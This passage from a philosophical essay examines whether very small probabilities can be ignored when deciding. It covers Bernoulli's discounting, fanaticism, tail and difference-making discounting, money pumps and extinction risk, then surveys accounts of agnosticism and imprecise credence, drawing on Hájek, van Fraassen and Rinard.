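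Finite stakes also remove the trouble with mixed strategies. A half chance of saving 8 billion people is worth half as much as saving them for certain, and going for a beer is worth next to nothing. The problem of rival gods becomes a problem of rival risks, which people can weigh against one another because subtracting one finite number from another always gives an answer. That answer may still be useless in practice. If an act has a tiny chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and a tiny chance of ending 10³⁰, its expected value is positive only if the first chance is larger, and nobody may be able to tell whether it is.

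Finite stakes are safe in this way only if they have an upper limit. In the St. Petersburg game, a player wins 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Every prize is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Ann, who thought the risk of extinction might fall as 1/*N*, has the same problem. She is sure that humanity will die out eventually, yet the expected number of centuries before it does is infinite. A project that halved humanity's chance of getting through the present century would leave her expectation infinite, just as Pascal's coin toss did. She can use stochastic dominance to reach the sensible conclusion that the project is a bad idea.

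An upper limit can still be very high. Tarsney cites an estimate by Bostrom that civilization descended from ours might support 10⁵² lives. If someone gives that estimate a credence of 1 per cent, and she can raise the chance of such a future by 10⁻³⁰, the expected gain is 10²⁰ lives, which is more than 10 billion times the number of people now alive. Her expected value is well defined, and the problems of the coin toss and the rival god don't affect it. A credence below 10⁻²² would bring the expected gain under one life, but she would need a reason for a credence that small. Otherwise she has to give up the malaria nets or stop choosing by expected value.

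## Ignoring small probabilities in decisions

The colleague at the malaria charity can still give the catastrophe zero decision weight, which means accepting that its probability is one in a million but ignoring it when she decides what to do. She has to defend this rule for making decisions, but nobody can fairly call her belief dogmatic.

### Bernoulli and Cramer

The rule of ignoring small probabilities is three centuries old. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, a mathematician from Basel, sent the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort an early form of the St. Petersburg game. One player throws a die until it shows a six, and the other pays him 1 coin if that takes one throw, doubling the payment for each extra throw. The expected payment is infinite, but the thrower is practically certain to get a six eventually and collect a finite sum. In a letter of February 1714, translated in *Correspondence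 of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Bernoulli concluded that people must count very improbable cases as nothing, however large the payment. He applied the same reasoning to big lotteries with one or two great prizes, where he thought a ticket was worth less than its share of the prize money.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, offered a different explanation in 1728. He replaced the die with a coin, so that the player gets 1 coin if heads comes up on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third and so on. He observed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play, and suggested that this was because huge sums bring no extra pleasure. If a prize above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) is worth no more to the player than 2²⁴, the game is worth 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that the real reason people refuse to pay 20 coins is that they regard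 winning more than that as impossible, so they never consider what they would do with a fortune.

Bernoulli also recognized the main weakness of his answer, that nobody can say exactly where a probability becomes small enough to ignore. If 1/99 is large enough to matter, it is hard to see why 1/100 is not. Where he drew the line changed his own valuation of the game. In 1728 he treated the 1/32 probability of winning 16 coins as zero and valued the game at 2 coins, but in 1732 he kept that probability and got 2½. Cramer wrote back that he could at least judge for himself how much wealth he could enjoy, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

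Bernoulli was partly describing how people behave. *People neglect small probability events* quotes the abstract of an experiment whose results supported his conjecture. The experiment varied how long the Petersburg gamble could last to find the level below which people consider a probability too small to matter.

The evidence from insurance is more mixed. In a 1993 laboratory study, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid for insurance against unlikely losses. Some bid nothing, as if the loss could not happen, and others bid far more than the expected loss, so an average of the bids would describe neither group. Bernoulli's rule fits the first group, while the second may give unlikely losses too much weight. But the fact that some people ignore a risk doesn't show that they are right to.

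### Monton and Smith

Bradley Monton revived the rule in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. He defined it as the view that people should discount small probabilities to zero "before maximizing expected utility" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*). Utility is a number for how much an outcome counts in a decision, which may differ from the outcome's value. Monton suggested a threshold of 1 in two quadrillion, according to Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024). Earlier writers had chosen much higher thresholds by asking which everyday risks people disregard. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 in 1777, and Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 in 1785.

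In the version of the game that pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, Monton's threshold keeps the first 50 tosses, worth 1 each, and drops the rest, so the game is worth about 50. (Barrett says 46, but the chance that the first heads comes on the 50th toss is about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, which is still above the threshold.)

The thresholds differ by a factor of up to 200 billion, and the colleague's case falls between them. Buffon and Condorcet would let her ignore a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Monton wouldn't let her ignore even a one-in-a-billion chance. She can't simply cite the view that small probabilities don't count, because its proponents disagree about whether hers is small.

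Monton's main reason for discounting small probabilities is that people who maximize expected utility can needlessly end up poor or close to death when they face the St. Petersburg game or Pascal's mugger. A defender of expected value may answer that the policy works well in the long run, since a person's average result over many gambles will probably be close to the expected one. Kosonen (2022) shows the limits of this answer with a story in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity. Tails brings everyone fifty years of excruciating pain, and heads brings an astronomical number of happy planets. People accept all 20 million offers because the expected value is enormous, but the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). They almost certainly get a billion years of torture, which they could have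 avoided by refusing every offer.

In 2014, Nicholas Smith argued for a weaker claim, that a rational person may ignore outcomes below some small probability but doesn't have to. This is easier to defend, but the colleague could use it only to answer somebody who calls her irrational for ignoring the catastrophe, not to call her more cautious friends irrational for worrying about it.

Rethink Priorities distinguishes between rounding down low objective chances, such as the chance of a long run of heads, and rounding down low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Someone who rounded down only the credences would give full weight to a one-in-ten-million chance of winning a fair lottery, but could ignore a mugger's claim that she considered equally likely, because her estimate for the mugger is mostly guesswork.

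### Fanaticism

Discounters want to avoid fanaticism, the view that for every finite good *x* and every probability *p* above zero, there is some finite good *y* such that a chance *p* of *y* is better than *x* for certain. How large *y* must be can depend on *x* and *p*.

Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if goods can be arbitrarily valuable, because a chance *p* of getting a good worth more than *x*/*p* has a higher expected value than a certain good worth *x*, however small *p* is. In an example from Barrett, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research into a mythical substance, which has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Maximizing expected value favors the research, which has an expected value of a billion lives.

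A person can take small risks seriously without accepting fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small. For example, they could sacrifice 100 lives to remove a one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people and still reject that view.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks, because one has to say where it goes wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a person on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

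| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

She dies that night, as she could have predicted. Each trade seemed an obvious improvement, yet she would have been far better off stopping at ten billion years. Even if each trade multiplied the chance by 0.999999, it would fall just as low after about 48 million trades.

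Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to rank such gambles has one of three unattractive features. If it is reckless, any sure good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some larger one, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. If it is timid, at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability. If it is non-transitive, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. On a non-transitive theory, she could approve of all 50,000 trades and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first.

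Few decision theorists want to give up transitivity, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with and less money. The remaining options are recklessness and timidity.

### Why some people accept fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for fanaticism on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Its central argument resembles the devil's trades, but with lives saved instead of years lived. As *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* explains, the argument needs only transitivity and the principle that a large enough increase in the prize can make up for a slight decrease in its probability. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, and accept judgments they know they would reject if they learned more.

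Barrett uses an example with small numbers to argue for this dependence on distant events. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism prefers saving 1 life for certain to a 0.2 chance of saving 1,000. A real case would involve a much smaller probability and a larger prize. Suppose also that other people will save some lives in a distant galaxy whatever she does. Each column below has a probability of 0.2.

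| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved far away | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if she takes the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if she saves 1 life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Whether or not she gambles, the total has a 0.2 chance each of being 1, 2, 3 and 4. The remaining 0.2 chance is of 1,000 if she gambles and 5 if she doesn't, so the gamble stochastically dominates the sure thing. If she accepts dominance, she must now gamble only because of what might happen in a galaxy she can't reach. If her choice shouldn't depend on that galaxy, she should have gambled before taking it into account.

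Beckstead and Thomas, who don't conclude that people should be reckless, point out that a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to a certain finite good. She already prefers the same chance of some larger finite good to the certain one, and an infinite good is better still. So she reaches Pascal's conclusion even if she never multiplies by infinity. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants choosing between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value, which these descendants are almost sure is impossible. If they were reckless, they would probably put nearly all their resources into the search, and would continue even as they grew more certain that it would fail.

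Cramer's solution avoids this by limiting how much any prize can count, which makes it timid. But the limit also distorts ordinary gambles. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life already come very close to the maximum, and a fair coin will decide between that life on heads and a short spell of misery on tails. The limit then implies that a person should refuse to increase the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years if doing so would add one second to the misery. Hardly anyone objects to fanaticism because of how it handles fair coins. Discounting is a more precise response to fanaticism because it changes only how people act on very small probabilities and leaves choices at even odds unchanged.

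### Grouping outcomes

Bernoulli's rule can exclude every outcome of a raffle or none, depending on how the outcomes are described. Suppose a million tickets pay $1, $2, $3 and so on up to $1 million, and the colleague ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 100,000. Each prize has a probability of one in a million, so she ignores all of them and has no basis for valuing a ticket. If she instead groups the prizes into those up to $500,000 and those above it, each group has a probability of one half, so she ignores neither.

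The same problem arises with catastrophes. "Everyone dies this century" might have a probability of one in 1,000, but someone who ignores small probabilities could divide it into asteroids, pandemics and wars, and then divide pandemics by pathogen and year, until every piece is negligible. Describing a danger in more detail doesn't reduce it, so the rule needs a standard for choosing the description.

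Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with ignoring improbable states of the world. A person who ignores them is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a much worse one. She also won't bet on a state she ignores, however good the terms. If she ignores the risk of extinction, she has no reason to accept a free offer to remove it.

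Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. A person ranks each option's possible results from worst to best and sets aside the two tails. A result is in the lower tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse is below the threshold, and in the upper tail if the chance of doing that well or better is below it. The person then compares the expected values of what remains and uses the tails only to break ties.

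For the raffle, she drops the nine smallest prizes and the nine largest, and the rest average $500,000.50, as before. If the organizers replace the top prize with $10¹⁵, the expected value rises to about a billion dollars, but her valuation doesn't change. How finely she describes the outcomes no longer matters, because she adds up probabilities from the ends. Under the tie-breaker, she should also accept free protection from a risk she would otherwise ignore.

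Tail discounting still has strange implications near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a person should prefer a 0.9 in 100,000 risk of killing everyone on Earth to a 1.1 in 100,000 risk of killing one stranger. Tail discounting also doesn't rule out long shots, since a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure good. It is hard to see why that gamble should be wise if one at 0.9 in 100,000 is foolish.

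### Cibinel's dilemma

Barrett's donor, who chose between saving 1,000 lives and funding research into a mythical substance, illustrates a deeper problem with tail discounting. Under tail discounting, she should save the 1,000 lives, because a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a glorious future lies far out in the upper tail. But suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist whatever she does. A future at least that good now has a probability slightly above 1 per cent, so it is no longer in the tail. The extra 10⁻¹⁸ from the research then counts in full, and she should fund the research even though it is still almost certain to achieve nothing.

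She could compare each option with what would happen anyway and ignore tiny chances of making an enormous difference. Barrett calls this difference-making discounting. She would then save the 1,000 lives, however likely the glorious future is for other reasons.

But she can now end up paying for a series of swaps that takes her back to where she started. Suppose she ignores any chance of 5 per cent or less, an unrealistically high threshold that keeps the numbers simple, and starts with a certain $1 million. Somebody offers her an extra $50 in return for a 5 per cent chance of losing the million. She ignores the chance and pays a small fee for the swap. A second swap offers another $50 for what is, measured from her new position, another 5 per cent chance of losing the million, and she pays for that too. She now has an extra $100 and a 10 per cent chance of having lost the million. When she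 compares this with the original certain million, 10 per cent is too much to ignore, so she pays a third fee to go back and ends up with what she started with, minus the three fees.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context. Circular preferences are also a familiar problem outside philosophy. A factory manager who dismisses each one-in-a-million risk as negligible may skip ten thousand precautions and end up with a total risk of about 1 per cent.

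### Kosonen's money pumps

A person who discounts can also lose money just by learning something. Kosonen considers this one of the hardest problems for the view. In Barrett's version, there are two boxes, and the threshold is again 5 per cent.

| | 5% | 5% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

She ignores the 5 per cent chance of a million dollars, so she values the risky box at $20. The safe box is worth $109, so she pays a little to swap the risky box for it. Then she learns whether the boxes are in the 90 per cent case or in one of the other two. In the 90 per cent case, she prefers the risky box because it holds $20 and the safe box holds $10. Otherwise, she prefers the risky box because it has an even chance of holding a million dollars, which she can't ignore. Either way, she pays to swap back. She could have kept the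 risky box without paying anything, and she knew from the start that she would want it back whatever she learned.

This breaks independence, an axiom of standard decision theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y if all else is equal. Here, she prefers the risky box to the safe one when considering the first two columns alone, but not when those columns have only a 10 per cent chance of applying, even though the third column also favors the risky box.

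Planning ahead doesn't necessarily help her. If she foresees that she will choose the risky box once she has the information, she may pay to get the safe one now, even though she could get either for free by waiting. She can avoid this by committing to the best overall plan, even when a choice it requires no longer looks best. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. It would require her to keep the safe box after learning that the risky one has an even chance of containing a million dollars.

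### Barrett's defense

Barrett grants most of this but argues that it is no reason to become a fanatic. He begins with the devil's trades, which seem to force the discounter to name an exact probability at which the trades stop being worthwhile. Any number she names will look arbitrary. Barrett says the boundary is vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't bald. Removing one hair never seems to make anyone bald, but it doesn't follow that nobody is bald. Bernoulli had already written that the limits of these small probabilities "are not precise".

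Vagueness is a good reply to the charge that any threshold is arbitrary, since some probabilities can be clearly negligible and others clearly not. It helps less in practice, because Buffon and Monton disagree about every probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in two quadrillion, and many estimates of catastrophic risk fall in that range. Barrett also admits that vagueness can't protect someone who judges each trade by the difference it makes. Such a person would accept the devil's offers one by one, paying for each, and then pay again to return to the first ticket.

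The distant galaxy argument depends on the principles that a person should respect stochastic dominance and that she should ignore whatever she can't affect. In reply, Barrett follows Jeffrey Russell and shows that these principles conflict for everyone, including fanatics, if value has no upper limit.

A spinner lands on left or right with equal probability. If it lands on left, ticket L pays 2. If it lands on right, L pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, determined by a coin. Ticket R is the same with left and right swapped, and uses the same coin. Each ticket alone is the St. Petersburg game, so they are equally good. But suppose a person already has one L ticket and can add either another L or an R.

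| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and another L | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| L and R | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 |

Adding R is always better by 2. So two equally good tickets stop being equally good once she takes into account something she can't change. Fanatics also have to give up one of these principles, so they can't complain when discounters do. Barrett would keep the idea that unaffected matters are irrelevant, which leads him towards difference-making discounting. The drawback is that he must sometimes choose a dominated option.

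He answers the money pumps in the same way, by arguing that a fanatic can lose any finite amount, while the discounter lost only a few small fees. Suppose a fanatic owns a St. Petersburg ticket and can swap it for another that uses a different coin and pays one dollar more at every stage. She pays a small fee for the better ticket, which is then played and pays some finite amount, perhaps $9 or $1,025. Whatever the result, she will pay any finite price to get her old ticket back, because she values an unplayed St. Petersburg ticket above any finite sum.

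Barrett concludes that discounting fares better than fanaticism, and he is right about the size of the losses. But his fanatic loses her money only when somebody offers her a game with no upper limit on the prizes, which nobody could honestly run, while the discounter can lose hers in a case that involves only two boxes and a million dollars. Someone who cares more about avoiding trouble in cases she might actually meet could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Barrett has shown that the objections don't favor fanaticism, but not that discounting has answered them.

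Tarsney takes a middle position. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes his argument that thoroughly rejecting fanaticism also leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone always prefers a slight improvement in every outcome to a small increase in the probability of an astronomically better one. After enough such choices, she can end up with a prospect she considers worse than her first. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. Like Smith's claim, this would let the colleague ignore some small probabilities without requiring anyone else to.

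Beckstead and Thomas raise another difficulty for a person who favors discounting but isn't certain of it. Suppose she handles uncertainty about decision theories like any other uncertainty, by maximizing expected utility, and gives some credence to a reckless theory. If her preferences match those of her theories wherever they all agree, her overall utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. One unbounded term makes the sum unbounded, so she has to act recklessly, however small her credence in the reckless theory. This is a version of Pascal's Revenge with finite stakes. She can avoid it by acting on the theory she considers most likely. A discounter has good reason to do so, because it would be inconsistent to discount other small probabilities but not the small probability that discounting is wrong.

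### Real catastrophes

Even if discounting small probabilities is rational, it may not allow anyone to ignore human extinction. Kosonen argues that discounting doesn't undermine the case for protecting the far future. The first question is whether extinction is improbable enough to discount. Chappell leaned towards a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe this century, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Someone who accepts a figure like that can't discount the catastrophe on any of the thresholds above. The colleague who puts the risk at one in a million can discount it on Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, but her conclusion then depends heavily on an estimate she will find hard to defend.

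A more serious difficulty is that any particular effort is unlikely to make a difference. Whether the effort is worthwhile can depend heavily on the version of the rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and a program costing $1 billion would lower it by one in 100,000, to 0.999 per cent. The program would save an expected 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $12,500 each.

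| Rule | Does the program count? |
|---|---|
| Tail discounting, threshold 1 in 10,000 | Yes, in full |
| Difference-making discounting, threshold 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Difference-making discounting, threshold 1 in two quadrillion | Yes, almost in full |

Under tail discounting, the program counts because it reduces the probability of extinction, which is already 1 per cent, well above the threshold. The same feature seemed like a defect in the case of the donor who paid for research into a mythical substance, but it seems much more reasonable here because most safety work lowers a substantial risk by a small amount. Difference-making discounting avoids the donor's odd choice, but it can also lead us to ignore the safety program, which has only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster.

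The same rule has awkward results for people who act together. Suppose a million donors each give $1,000 to the program. If each donation contributes equally, it has a one in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction. On Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, each donor should keep the money. If they all do, the program never starts, and together they give up a one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone. Voting raises the same problem. Parfit's voter had a one in 100 million chance of deciding the election, so under the high thresholds everyone should stay at home.

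Kosonen therefore discusses reasons for and against looking at the chance that a person's group makes a difference. One problem is how to choose the group. Together, the million donors have a one in 100,000 chance, which is still below Buffon's threshold. If they include everyone else who works on reducing the risk, the combined chance may be above it. But a person can make almost any effort count, even the donation to research into a mythical substance, by placing it in a large enough group. The colleague at the malaria charity would need a principled reason to leave herself out of the group working on extinction, and people who want her to join would need one to include her.

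## What agnosticism about a scenario is

The colleague who said "I don't know" never claimed that the catastrophe was impossible, or even very unlikely, so she can answer the charge of dogmatism without a rule for ignoring small probabilities. But people use "agnostic" for several states of mind, and evidence affects each one differently.

Suppose a stranger hands the colleague an urn and tells her that either all of its marbles are green or exactly one in ten is. She has no idea which. Rinard (2013) uses this urn in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* to ask how someone who starts with no evidence can learn. The colleague draws marbles one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. A green marble is ten times as likely if all the marbles are green, so each green one she draws multiplies the odds of the all-green urn by ten.

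### Four kinds of agnostic

She might have a middling precise credence, giving each of two possibilities 0.5 because she has no reason to favor either. This is a definite opinion, since it commits her to accepting a bet at anything better than even odds. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, thinks that ignorance often doesn't justify an opinion that definite. He could place the length of an Elizabethan play within some range, but he couldn't give a probability that it has exactly 16,633 words, even if somebody insisted on one.

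She might instead have an imprecise credence. Philosophers usually model this as a set of probability functions, each of which is one way of making her opinion precise. Whatever is true of every member of the set is definitely part of her opinion, and she has no settled view where the members differ. If the members assign the claim that all the marbles are green values from 0.1 to 0.9, her credence is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

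Intervals are meant to reflect limited evidence, not poor arithmetic. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* rejects imprecise credences but explains their appeal well. In its example, a person gets every computer and brain upgrade she could want, but no further evidence about whether there is a God. It still seems that she would go wrong by settling on a very precise probability.

Intervals can also be too exact. *Representing Vague Opinion* (McKaughan and Drake, 2012) describes Pierre, an imagined Alaskan fisherman who thinks it about three times as likely as not that he will catch a king salmon of over 80 pounds tomorrow. An interval from 0.6 to 0.9 roughly fits his opinion. But it has a sharp cutoff at 0.6 and treats 0.65 and 0.75 alike, although Pierre probably favors 0.75.

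A third possibility is that she has suspended judgment. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) argues that this is an attitude in its own right and not just a lack of belief. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment. Having thought about a question isn't enough either. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One realizes that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. The other has barely started thinking when the plumber arrives, and he forgets about the question. Neither has a belief about the jury, but Friedman counts only the first as agnostic. By this standard, someone at the malaria charity who changes the subject whenever extinction comes up is not agnostic about it.

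Hájek (1998), in *Agnosticism meets Bayesianism*, remarked that suspending belief in a claim sounds like an act, which nobody could perform without having the claim in mind. Friedman thinks that people usually become agnostic about a question by considering it, but that something else, such as a blow to the head, might also make them agnostic.

A person who suspends judgment may still lean one way and may even have a precise credence. I can suspend judgment about whether a die will land on six while giving that outcome a probability of 1/6. Some philosophers identify suspended judgment with having any precise credence between 0 and 1. Friedman objected that a person may sometimes suspend judgment about a claim that must get a credence of 0, and *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that her argument conflates two kinds of missing evidence. Ferrari and Incurvati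 (2021) agree with Friedman that agnosticism is more than a lack of belief, but deny that it is the same as suspended judgment.

Finally, the colleague might have no credence. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek distinguishes this from assigning a genuine possibility a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or imprecise. According to Hájek and Jackson, the apophatic tradition offers a religious motive for having no credence. It holds that God is beyond all human description, so perhaps no probability, precise or imprecise, is appropriate.

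Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, gives a reason to distinguish having no credence from having the interval from 0 to 1. Conditionalization can never change a credence of 0 or 1, so someone who starts with the whole interval keeps it whatever she learns. Duncan calls such a person "rigidly uncertain" and doubts that anyone really is. Someone without a credence has made no such commitment and can form a credence later.

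| State | At first | After one green marble | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise credence | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Imprecise credence | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.999 |
| Suspended judgment | Undecided | Undecided, or she forms a belief | Undecided, or she forms a belief |
| No credence | None | None, unless she forms one | None, unless she forms one |

Two marbles are enough to bring the precise and imprecise credences close together. Conditionalization deals only with numbers, so it doesn't determine when someone should stop suspending judgment, and a person without a credence has nothing to update. Both people can respond sensibly to the marbles, but they need some other principle to do so.

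### Van Fraassen's agnostic

The interval from 0.1 to 0.9 causes no trouble because its lower end is above zero. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that an agnostic's interval always starts at zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that van Fraassen thinks science aims at theories that are right about everything people can observe, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that much. His "scientific agnostic" about electrons therefore expects experiments to turn out as the theory predicts, but neither believes nor disbelieves the theory itself. If her credence in the theory were 0.3, a long run of successful predictions could push it close to 1 and make her a believer. If her credence is instead an interval that starts at zero, its lower bound stays at zero however many predictions succeed.

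The journal *Analysis* published an exchange about van Fraassen's proposal in 1998. Hájek disputed the claim that all agnostics have such an interval, and Duncan finds him convincing. Monton also judged the proposal inadequate in *Bayesian agnosticism and constructive empiricism* (1998). Van Fraassen answered in *The agnostic subtly probabilified*, where he distinguished the scientific agnostic from the "scientific gnostic", who believes that the theories she accepts are true.

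Van Fraassen's proposal allows someone to be agnostic about a claim but not about its denial. This conflicts with the natural view, which Friedman holds, that anybody who is agnostic about whether there are electrons is equally agnostic about whether there are none, though she notes that van Fraassen and Hájek discussed this view and that it can be disputed. Suppose an agnostic's interval for electrons runs from 0 to 0.3. Her interval for there being no electrons must then run from 0.7 to 1. Because it doesn't start at zero, the proposal doesn't count her as agnostic about that claim. She can be agnostic about both claims only if her interval runs from 0 to 1, and then no experiment will ever change it.

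The colleague with the urn is another counterexample, because her interval from 0.1 to 0.9 seems to count as agnostic. So agnosticism doesn't require an interval that reaches zero, but it might permit one.

### The skeptical agnostic

Two years later, Hájek (2000) used that possibility against Pascal in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*. Pascal's argument is supposed to work for everyone except strict atheists. Hájek points out that one person's imprecise opinion might include a strict atheist's probability function. He describes a "skeptical agnostic", whose credence in God runs from 0 to some number *x*.

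Wagering is the better choice under every member above zero. Under the member at zero, the better choice depends only on how a religious life compares with a secular one in a world without God. If she would be happier with the secular life, her members support different choices. Hájek concludes that rationality doesn't require her to wager, even though she isn't certain that God doesn't exist.

Duncan, who isn't a believer himself, thinks "dogmatic agnostic" would be a better name for her. Conditionalization leaves a probability of zero unchanged, so her interval will always start at zero, and nothing could make her a believer. He can easily imagine being converted himself. He would be convinced if a voice from above spoke and a sea then parted, provided that many independent witnesses saw it and some of them had cameras. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky would also convince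 him.

Hájek defends the skeptical agnostic by saying that her interval might reflect what she would say ("it could be as low as 0") or how she would bet. She would pay nothing for a ticket worth $1 if God exists and wouldn't sell one for less than *x* dollars. Duncan replies that this shows only that some people have such an interval, not that they should. He adds that she would have to refuse a ticket that costs a penny and pays $100 million if God exists, which hardly seems rational.

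The penny example is less damaging than it looks. The ticket is worth buying at any credence above one in 10 billion. If the agnostic removed zero from her set but kept every positive number up to *x*, the set would still include credences below one in 10 billion, and no price above zero would be worth paying at every credence in it. So if refusing the ticket is irrational, removing zero doesn't solve the problem. Besides, she has to refuse only if she follows a very cautious rule for choosing, and other rules would let her buy the ticket.

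### Rinard's case against zero

In *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, Rinard (2018) accepts that the Wager fails for anyone whose credence interval includes zero. But she gives three arguments that no rational person has such an interval for a contingent claim, one that could be either true or false. If she is right, an agnostic whose credence interval for God's existence runs from 0 to 1/100, excluding both ends, still has to wager.

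Neiva, in *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, identifies the norm behind Rinard's reasoning as the requirement that every probability function in a rational person's set give a contingent claim a higher probability than a contradiction and a lower one than a logical truth. Rinard's 2013 paper supports this norm with considerations about comparison, entailment and learning. She directed them at philosophers such as James Joyce, who recommend the interval from 0 to 1 when there is no evidence, but they also apply to assigning a probability of exactly zero.

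The argument from comparison uses two urns, one containing only green marbles and the other with unknown contents. Someone drawing from each should be more confident of getting green from the all-green urn. On the standard reading of the model, she is definitely more confident of one claim than another only if every member ranks them that way. So no member can assign probability 1 to drawing green from the unknown urn. If we replace the all-green urn with an all-red one, the same reasoning rules out 0, because she should be more confident of drawing green from the unknown urn than from the all-red one.

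This argument is persuasive about marbles. It works against the skeptical agnostic only if she is definitely more confident that God exists than that a bachelor is married, and she may say that she isn't sure even of that. Many philosophers hold that God's existence is either necessary or impossible, and Hájek and Jackson suggest that her interval might then rightly include both 0 and 1. On that view, Rinard's conclusion wouldn't apply, because it covers only contingent claims. An asteroid strike is contingent, so the colleague at the malaria charity can't use the same defense.

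Rinard extends the comparison to intervals that nearly reach 0 and 1. Suppose a third urn holds a million marbles, all green except one. The person should also be more confident of getting green from this urn than from the mystery urn, so no probability in her interval can be above 999,999 in a million. Similarly, she should be less confident of getting green from an urn with only one green marble in a million, so the bottom of her interval must be above one in a million.

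But people disagree about such comparisons when the event is a catastrophe. If the colleague is more confident that everyone will die this century than that she would draw the one green marble, her interval starts above one in a million. If she can't say, the argument raises her lower bound only as far as the comparisons she is willing to make.

Rinard credits the argument from entailment to Miriam Schoenfield. If Q entails P but P doesn't entail Q, then someone with no empirical evidence should be more confident of P than of Q. "An asteroid will kill everyone on a Tuesday" entails "an asteroid will kill everyone", so every member must give the shorter claim a higher probability. No member can give the shorter claim zero, because the longer claim would then need a probability below zero. People can always add a detail to a contingent claim, so no member can give any contingent claim zero.

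We should be more confident that the dart will hit the midpoint than that it will hit the midpoint on a Tuesday, because the first claim is less specific, yet ordinary probabilities give both claims zero. Either being more confident doesn't always mean having a higher probability, or people need infinitesimal probabilities. A defender of zero could also use this to resist the argument from comparison, but a catastrophe, as before, isn't like a dart hitting an exact point. The argument also applies only to a person without empirical evidence, so it doesn't rule out a zero that somebody reaches by learning.

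### When the lower bound doesn't move

The argument from learning uses the earlier urn, whose marbles are either all green or one-tenth green. Suppose a person starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and then draws four billion marbles, all green. She should now be at least more confident than not that every marble in the urn is green, but her interval still runs from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this failure to move "inertia."

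Rinard points out that removing the members at exactly 0 and 1, which conditionalization can't change, doesn't help. An interval that contains every number between 0 and 1, but not the ends, also stays the same after four billion green marbles.

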